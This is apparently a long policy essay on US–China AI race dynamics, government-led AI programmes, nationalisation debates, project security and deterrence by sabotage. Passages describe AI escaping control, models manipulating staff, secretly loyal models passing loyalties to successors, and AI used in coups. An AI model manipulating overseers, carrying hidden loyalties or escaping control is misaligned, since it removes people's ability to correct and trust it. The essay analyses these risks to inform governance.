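*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why a larger lead should help. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

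Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It is therefore content to lose as long as s is no higher than

s = Δ/e,

and this is the safety level the leader chooses, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of a safe outcome, and a lead of 0.4 gives 40%.

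This lends Aschenbrenner support, since doubling the lead doubles the chance of safety. But halving the enmity has the same effect. With two teams and μ at 1, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. So a policy that widens the lead but makes rivals more hostile could fail to reduce the risk.

Knowing each other's capabilities can also make matters worse, because teams that know they are nearly level cut precautions to get ahead. For two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50% if neither knew any team's capability, including its own. Aschenbrenner's plan requires showing rivals where they stand, which would calm them only if the gap turned out to be wide.

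Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always builds the AI, and the teams in their model can't stop, negotiate, steal or attack. The model is therefore useful for thinking about the value of a lead within a race, but not for deciding whether a government should enter one.

### When second place is worth something

A newer model gives a bleaker result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that could each deploy an AI worth V if it is safe. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both countries suffer a loss of D. Deploying it costs I, and the country that comes second receives a share S of the value. The payoffs are

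leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A country deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and deployment begins when V reaches

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

The size of the disaster has no effect on this threshold. It does affect whether deploying is a good idea, which requires the leader's payoff to be above zero, or V to be greater than

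[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse disaster makes this region larger because it raises the second threshold but not the first.

The table shows this calculation when the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and each country loses 100 in a catastrophe.

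| Share for second place | Countries deploy once V reaches | Deploying is worthwhile once V reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 20% | 33 | 150 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 45% | 200 | 218 |

A 20% share for second place barely helps. The region disappears only at just over 45%, when second place is worth nearly as much as first, and at an even split nobody has any reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner's promise of shared benefits would have to be very generous to slow a race, and rivals would have to believe it while the race was still going on. But for a government, the value of second place includes survival and independence, so a credible promise of non-interference might be worth much more than a share of the profits.

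The cancellation relies on the strong assumption that if a country waits, its rival deploys immediately and at the same risk. If waiting led the rival to wait too, neither would suffer the catastrophe, and D would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges the difference, citing work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result applies to the final stretch of a race, and it is a good reason to avoid reaching that stage.

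A country's confidence in its own caution makes the problem worse. If it thinks its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, then going first appears to cut the risk of an unsafe deployment by 10 percentage points. If coming second brings no benefit, that reduction is enough to justify deployment, so the country would deploy even an AI with no other value. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in the public statements of several AI company leaders. Both sides can reason this way at once, though at least one of them must be wrong about whose AI is safer.

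### Whether racing is the best reply

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with such payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then argue that these numbers overstate the payoff of racing. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because haste increases several risks that aligned AI alone would not remove, such as preventive war and deliberate misuse. Developing AI twice as fast also halves the time researchers have to use each generation for safety work before the next one arrives. And tests that show a system to be dangerous are of little use to a country that can't risk stopping. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because theft or sabotage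 might prevent a decisive advantage, which might also require a lead of many generations instead of one.

With the new numbers, racing is no longer better in every case, but it is never worse. A country gets 3 either way if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore needs further support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has other benefits and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

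Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put a much higher value on mutual restraint. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing for it would therefore be self-defeating. An AI able to overwhelm the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the few people directing it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race.

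How much trust this takes depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers, racing is better unless the rival is certain to hold back. All these payoffs are invented, but the comparison shows that the two sides would need to settle how much worse it is to race alone than for nobody to race.

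Katzke and Futerman also explain how a careful government could end up racing. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build it themselves. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, even without complete trust. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

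### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the United States could lose a race, start a war or lose control of AI, and that declaring a race might bring one about. They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed some sales of powerful chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying on the issue comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

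This evidence means that American policy could still affect what China decides, but it doesn't rule out a race. Secret programmes are hard to see, and Chinese companies competing for customers could reach dangerous capabilities without any national plan.

Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures they would normally reject. Nathan Sears, whose work Katzke and Futerman quote, studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that great powers tended to fail to deal with such dangers when they put national security ahead of humanity as a whole. On this view, Aschenbrenner's essay could make the contest with China that it predicts more likely, by persuading officials that survival depends on winning.

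The language may partly reflect existing conflicts of interest between governments, which tend to make them talk about national security and would make restraint difficult whatever words they used. But the criticism is particularly damaging to a plan that requires officials to be alarmed enough to build a lead and then calm enough to offer rivals a settlement. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after it became clear that Germany had none. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

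### Why rivals would wait, and why they would believe the offer

China would also have to let the United States get far enough ahead to make its offer. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma. If Chinese espionage works, the United States loses its lead. If American security is good enough to stop the espionage, China may conclude that only an attack can prevent its defeat.

They think China would hold off only if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how close the United States was, or believed it could still win. If China didn't understand, it would not be racing, which would remove the main reason for the American programme. Progress would be difficult to hide because the programme would use enormous amounts of power and hardware. And if China had a real chance of winning, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. A large lead therefore reduces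 the risk from the AI but raises the risk of war.

Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem, since he expects tremendous incentives for first strikes and notes that countries would want to disable a rival's data centres before it pulled away for good. Both countries' nuclear arsenals are a strong reason not to try. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect to keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction might not attack. That would help to keep the peace during the race, but these leaders would also see little reason to accept the American offer. For the plan to work, they would have to change their minds after losing the ability to attack but before the United States needed their cooperation.

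Even if China waited, it would have reason to doubt the promise. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because a country with a decisive advantage could break its word without punishment. A later president might not feel bound by the deal. Aschenbrenner's own essay says the free world must prevail, and Katzke and Futerman point out that public calls for military superiority give Beijing clear grounds for fear.

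The United States could make its promise more credible by sharing compute, or by making the offer earlier, while China could still retaliate if the United States broke it. Either step would reduce the lead or the bargaining power it was supposed to provide.

### If the rival races anyway

None of this helps much if China is determined to build superintelligence whatever the United States does. American restraint would then give China the lead, and the world would have only the precautions Beijing chose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they argue that no rival is certain to. This leaves a gap, since a government has to decide under uncertainty, and even a modest chance of a determined Chinese effort could justify keeping a lead in reserve.

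The United States could widen its lead without building superintelligence any sooner by protecting its model weights, making distillation harder and selling fewer advanced chips. These measures slow the rival, leave more time for safety research and are useful whether or not there is a race. They carry some risk, because better security removes theft as an alternative to attack, and chip controls increase resentment. But they avoid the worst feature of a race, that the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay in front.

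A leader can also share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning applies to alignment methods, though some may also make AI more useful and so help a rival catch up.

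### The nuclear monopoly as a test

The United States has held a lead of this kind before. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, just over four years before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That lead was twice as long as the one Aschenbrenner hopes for.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect every country. No state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and the plan was never adopted. Historians still disagree about how seriously either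 government wanted an agreement.

Stalin responded to the American lead by ordering a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. Spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied the design of an American bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it closely. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test, but the test took place that August. The United States had overestimated its lead by about four years, largely because it underestimated a determined rival with stolen plans.

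This is a discouraging precedent for making an offer from a position of strength, although neither side started a preventive war. The Soviets objected that they were being asked to give up their own programme while the other side kept the weapon and promised to behave later. China would probably raise the same objection.

Aschenbrenner could answer that a few years with superintelligence would be worth far more than a few years with the bomb. In 1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe and good reason to think it could catch up. If China had no such prospects, it would find an offer harder to refuse. But it would also have less reason to trust the offer, because it would have even less protection than the Soviet Union had if the United States broke its promise.

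He also cites the later nuclear bargain, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for not building weapons. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and had helped draft the text. The bargain restrained countries without the bomb, while the Soviet Union, the main rival, helped enforce it as a nuclear power. It is therefore a better model for an offer to smaller states than for one to China.

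## What a government-led programme would do

A government can bargain with a lead in AI only if it controls the systems that provide the lead, and American companies control them now. In "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of national programme will change this by 2027 or 2028. In such a programme, a government directs or controls frontier AI development, whoever owns the companies. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks every alternative is worse.

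Aschenbrenner gives the programme at least six jobs. The last column of the table is a judgement about the least a government would have to do for each.

| Job | What Aschenbrenner has in mind | What it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Vetting researchers, guarding data centres, keeping model weights from foreign spies | Government direction and money |
| Chain of command | Making sure no chief executive controls the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal | Laws that bind companies and officials |
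| Safety decisions | Choosing whether to delay a training run when the tests are ambiguous | Rules at first, direction in an emergency |
| Defence | Using superintelligence to protect networks, infrastructure and armed forces | Contracts |
| Alliances | Pooling chips, researchers and industry with other democracies | Diplomacy |
| Enforcement | Keeping superintelligence from hostile states and terrorists, and shutting down rogue systems | State power, but not ownership of AI companies |

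None of these clearly requires the government to own an AI company. The case for a large government role is strongest in security, because intelligence agencies know methods of attack that companies have never seen. But Lockheed Martin builds secret aircraft under strict government rules and is still a private company.

Companies and officials already do some of the defensive work together without mergers or nationalisation. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, eight technology companies and the US government urged everyone to move quickly to newer encryption after AI companies made discoveries that affect the security of cryptography.

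Safety decisions are harder. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model. No regulation written years earlier would settle that decision. He is right that somebody would need the authority to make it quickly, and that rival companies might all keep going unless someone could stop them all at once. But Congress could give an official that power over training runs without taking over the companies, much as a regulator can shut down a nuclear reactor it doesn't own.

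### From contracts to confiscation

Aschenbrenner does not think the government has to put AI researchers on the military payroll, though he doesn't rule it out. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture in which the AI companies and cloud providers merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He points out that even this would give private companies an unusually large role in such a dangerous technology, since they are allowed to make parts of a nuclear weapon but not to possess a finished one.

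Contracts are the easiest form to arrange, but they give the government the least control. A company with plenty of other customers can refuse the terms.

A merger would end the race between the companies that joined it and leave fewer systems that could escape control. If each of ten developers had a 5% chance of losing control of its system, merging them would cut the overall risk from about 40% to 5%, provided the merged company was no more careless than the separate ones. But a single spy could then steal every company's best ideas, and no rival would be left to notice the merged company's mistakes.

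The government could also compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act also gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce supplies. A president might therefore reserve so many chips for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would achieve much the same as nationalisation without the government buying any shares. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this without new legislation.

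Outright nationalisation would be very expensive. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget (Harris and Harris, 2025). *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Gladstone AI report that gives this figure, proposes that private investors keep paying for more capable AI in return for profits from models that are safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

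A government can own a project without running it. During the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plutonium factories at Hanford, but the chemical company DuPont built and operated them. Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would be the best agency to oversee a superintelligence project, but most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run it well from day to day.

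The nuclear comparison can also mislead. The government was the bomb's only customer, whereas private investors have already funded most of the AI industry and expect a return. Someone in charge of a superintelligence could ask it for anything, while a nuclear missile leaves little to choose beyond where to aim and whether to fire. The codes and keys that work for missiles would therefore protect against only a small part of the danger.

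### Arguments over ownership

The most radical proposal, from the American left, is for the government to take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes this case in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He argues that a few untrustworthy billionaires control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction, and that this is a question of who governs the country. He scorns a bill drafted by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argues that only the state is powerful enough to confront these owners, and proposes using the Defense Production Act.

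The legal route is doubtful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes, so Ackerman's plan would probably need a new law and a very different Supreme Court.

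Ackerman's argument about power is stronger than his legal one. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers predict, voters have good reason to object to a handful of unelected people controlling it. Aschenbrenner makes nearly the same argument from the other side of politics when he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal. But taking the companies from their owners would put the AI under whoever is president, so Ackerman's proposal also needs safeguards against the president.

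*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government-led programme. Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or even public ownership, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to leave alone, and he sees AI as just the latest case.

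That history is a reason to distrust vague appeals to safety, and governments tend to keep powers they acquire in an emergency. But it is weaker evidence about AI itself, because some technologies, such as uranium enrichment, have needed strict control. Thierer's objection is strongest against nationalisation and much weaker against an order to protect model weights from foreign spies.

### A project designed to stop

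Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised government AGI project safer if one happens: ways to report danger, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, independent auditors and risk assessors, a division for intelligence and crisis planning, research into verifying treaties, and a plan for using AI to do research. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development.

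Reports would go to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The choice of factor would greatly affect how often the leadership received reports. In the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse examined, OpenAI tested its models again after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

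Urgent warnings would use a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even that might be slow for an intelligence explosion. If AI research ran at 30 times its normal speed, an hour would bring more than a day's worth of ordinary progress.

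Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as Toyota's factory workers can halt the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model beforehand in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide when to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power, which is one reason a junior employee could stop the work only briefly.

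The board would also have to approve each large model before and after its main training, before anyone in the project used it, and before it got access to more systems or data. Each time, researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a major meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

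Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for an AI much more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules would therefore probably have to pause. This is the best feature of the design and the one a government in a hurry would be most tempted to remove. Aschenbrenner's plan sets aside a few months of a two-year lead for safety, but a board waiting for a scientific breakthrough could need much longer.

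Large secret projects also become hard to stop. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. To reduce the pressure to continue, Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who track China's progress from those building the AI, since builders who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but have no say over whether to continue.

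The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its own research. If AI increased output 30-fold and the number of human reviewers stayed the same, they could check only about 3% of the work as carefully as before. They would have to leave the rest to AI reviewers, which might share the faults of the AI that did the work. A fixed limit is sensible, but the project would lose much of the speed that was the government's reason for starting it.

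### What it would take to keep the project secure

Harris and Harris investigated for a year and spoke to more than 100 people, including former special forces operators who toured a data centre with them. One operator described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion facility. The facility's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The simplest versions of the attack would be cheap to prevent, but nobody had done so.

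Many weak points are in ordinary equipment. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Someone who tampered with these chips could gain deep access to the server. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese parts, which could be used for sabotage. Replacing these suppliers would take years.

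Sabotage can also make theft easier. If the government builds one extremely secure data centre and an enemy destroys it, the project has to stop or move its work to ordinary data centres, where the enemy can steal the weights more easily. Protecting the weights therefore requires protecting the data centre and, in a close race, having a secure spare.

The project's staff would be harder to secure than its buildings. A researcher at a leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens. The Chinese government can threaten relatives who still live in China. If the project excluded all these researchers, it would lose much of its talent and treat thousands of loyal people as suspects. Harris and Harris instead propose quicker and better vetting, including an expansion of a scheme that gives foreign scientists limited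 access to secret work.

One expert in the report thought it would take 18 months to two years of heavy investment to reach level four of the five-level security scale, which is enough to resist most operations by leading intelligence services. On that estimate, if the government started in early 2028, it would reach level four in late 2029 or early 2030, about when Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence. Starting earlier would help even if no national programme followed. Level five would almost certainly need new buildings.

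Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published version blacks out many of the methods of attack. Harris and Harris are relaying a professional judgement, without published proof, when they write that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The claims about weak supply chains and long building times are easier to believe, because they don't depend on knowing what spies have already done.

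Harris and Harris also insist that the project should disrupt Chinese AI development from the start, because purely defensive security would fail. They accept that this could provoke retaliation. The disruption would also make it harder for China to believe a later promise that the United States only wanted peace.

### Washington's record so far

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, but Congress has not created one. A year after the recommendation, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his executive order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. This makes the government a large user of AI for science but leaves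 the development of frontier models to the companies.

The government has come closest to taking control in a contract dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of citizens or for autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. Democratic senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to deal with emergencies and protect national security. *What is “AI nationalism”?*, in nss magazine, reports that the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a national security risk and that OpenAI signed a contract that left operational decisions to the government.

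OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about nationalisation soon afterwards. He called it unlikely on the current path but said close partnership with governments was very important (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). Trump used the same word in June, proposing "a partnership in this revolution" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune traced the idea to the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it a few days earlier.

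In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump that was much gentler than nationalisation. It promised internal controls, audits and oversight by the companies' boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

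On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The Force is a task force with no laboratory, and it has 120 days to report. Its duties include planning responses to threats that use AI, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI.

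Most recently, on 3 December, the six companies and the Force agreed on dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that these controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards are due by the end of January, and the companies also aim to have independent board members review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

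Congress may go further, since Democrats will control it from January. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will seek binding limits on AI, perhaps with some Republican help. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and has resisted anything that might slow it down.

Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would start to take superintelligence seriously around 2026. His prediction of a government programme runs to 2028, so it could still come true, but so far there is no merged company, secret research site or very large appropriation. He would answer that governments are slow to act but then move quickly. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, the first committee achieved little, and the full American effort began only in December 1941.

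A sudden start would also be dangerous, because a president could take control of the best models within days of a frightening attack, while the safeguards in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would take months to legislate. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic shows that officials can resort to compulsion long before anyone has set up a board, a vetting system or a clear chain of command.

### When a coup no longer needs soldiers

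In response to fears of government power, Aschenbrenner argues that the American armed forces could already seize control of the country, but that laws, courts and habits stop them, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. He trusts these institutions more than the governing boards of AI companies, which he thinks failed the first time they were tested.

But generals can refuse only while the government needs them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and ordered an attack on the Russian parliament building. An elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed after three days. If the plotters had commanded an army of obedient machines, they would not have needed the unit's cooperation.

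In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the AI systems it helped build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning a takeover.

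All three could happen inside a private company, and Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive with automated researchers could carry out a coup without any employee's help. A president with automated researchers could do the same. A national programme would move this power from several company leaders to a head of state, who already commands an army and the police. If the AI could also keep whoever controlled it in power, a coup might be permanent.

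In an earlier essay, Hadshar and Davidson argued that centralising Western AI development in one project was probably a mistake, largely because of the danger of tyranny. With several competing developers, it is harder for anyone to gain exclusive access to the best AI, but more people have a chance to build secret loyalties into an AI or release something dangerous. A single project is better if the people in charge are trustworthy and accidents and theft are a greater worry than tyranny.

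Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, although the design includes an emergency plan for a coup from within, which might involve shutting down the AI or sending in the military. The plan could work against a group of rebellious engineers, but it would be useless if the coup's leader commanded the military.

### Testing the checks

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the programme's senior officials. This would be an improvement on the Manhattan Project, which neither the vice-president nor Congress as a whole knew about. Confirmation gives the Senate a say over who gets the job but much less over what they do afterwards. A president can dismiss an official who refuses an order and temporarily appoint someone more compliant.

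Hastings-Woodhouse's board has a similar weakness. It is modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the Senate confirms for fixed terms. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner whose term had not ended. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a special inspector general to audit the project, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night in January 2025. Independent overseers can still raise the alarm when a president removes them, but this helps only if Congress or the courts have time to respond.

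Requiring several people to approve each important use of the AI makes abuse harder. Suppose five overseers each have a 20% chance of going along with an unlawful order. If any one of them can block it and they decide independently, the order gets through about once in 3,000 attempts. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, the five would block about 23% of lawful orders, which could be disastrous during an attack.

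Letting three of the five overseers decide would cut wrongful refusals to about 0.1%, but 6% of unlawful orders would get through. If a president chose all five for their loyalty and they always voted together, 20% would get through, the same as with a single overseer. The number of overseers therefore matters less than whether different people appoint them. Congress, the courts and the president could each choose some, and nobody should be able to remove them all.

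Overseers also need to know what is happening. Harris and Harris heard dozens of complaints that AI companies use their policy staff to filter what officials learn. They want overseers to speak directly to researchers, and would stop anyone from using a highly persuasive AI alone. A second person watching would make it harder for such an AI to talk an official into a bad decision.

A more ambitious check is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as the KGB unit did in 1991. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI in companies and government from helping with coups, with outside experts checking for secret loyalties. Such a system could follow instructions in ordinary work but refuse to help cancel an election or hide its actions from a court.

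Someone still has to decide which orders are unlawful. Judges disagree about emergency powers, and an AI that blocked a legitimate order during a war could lead to many deaths. A safer design would have the AI refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders and send disputed ones to several overseers. But retraining could remove these refusals. Researchers have to be able to retrain the model to correct its mistakes, and anyone who can do that secretly can also remove its refusal to help with a coup.

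The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early and much milder version of this problem. Anthropic set limits on what its AI would do, and the Pentagon treated them as an obstacle to national defence. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments should make military decisions, but a government planning something illegal could make the same argument. The limits are more likely to last if Congress writes them into law and if changing the model requires approval from people who don't work for the president.

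### Sharing control with allies

Other countries could provide a check from outside. Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies to join the American effort. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and to use the bomb against others only with each other's consent.

The agreement did not last. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, partly because most of its members had never heard of the deal. Two years later Britain gave up its right to be consulted, and in 1952 it tested its own bomb. A secret promise between two leaders is a poor safeguard once one of their countries has the weapon.

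A public treaty could do better, and some writers propose modelling one on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. The United States began with a majority of the votes but later accepted a smaller share, and other countries joined because this was cheaper than competing. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further, proposing a single international laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else.

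Either kind of project would move more slowly than a national one, and every new member would bring more potential spies. China would probably see an alliance of democracies as an American project with more money. But the allies have bargaining power that Britain lacked in 1946, because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, and the United States can't quickly replace either.

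That influence would be strongest before the data centres were finished, because chips keep working after deliveries stop. Allies who wanted a lasting say would have to secure it early, for example by putting their own staff in the data centres and holding some of the keys needed to run or retrain the AI. An American president who would not accept such limits from Congress seems unlikely to accept them from the Netherlands, unless that were the only way to get the chips.

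## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

Countries that supply machines or memory for advanced chips can bargain for a say in an American AI programme, and a country that supplies neither can still threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that the great powers will make such threats against each other. They expect that if one state bids for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and that this prospect should deter every government from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

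Rivals have reason to act against an AI project whether or not the AI stays under control, because its owner could use it to dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the owner's allies would worry about losing control.

MAIM is partly a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as a possible default, because AI development could stall without any agreement if sabotage is easy enough. MAIM is also a policy proposal, under which governments would discuss what would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

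Two other policies accompany the threat. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, who have no large data centres to sabotage. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making sure no rival gets far ahead.

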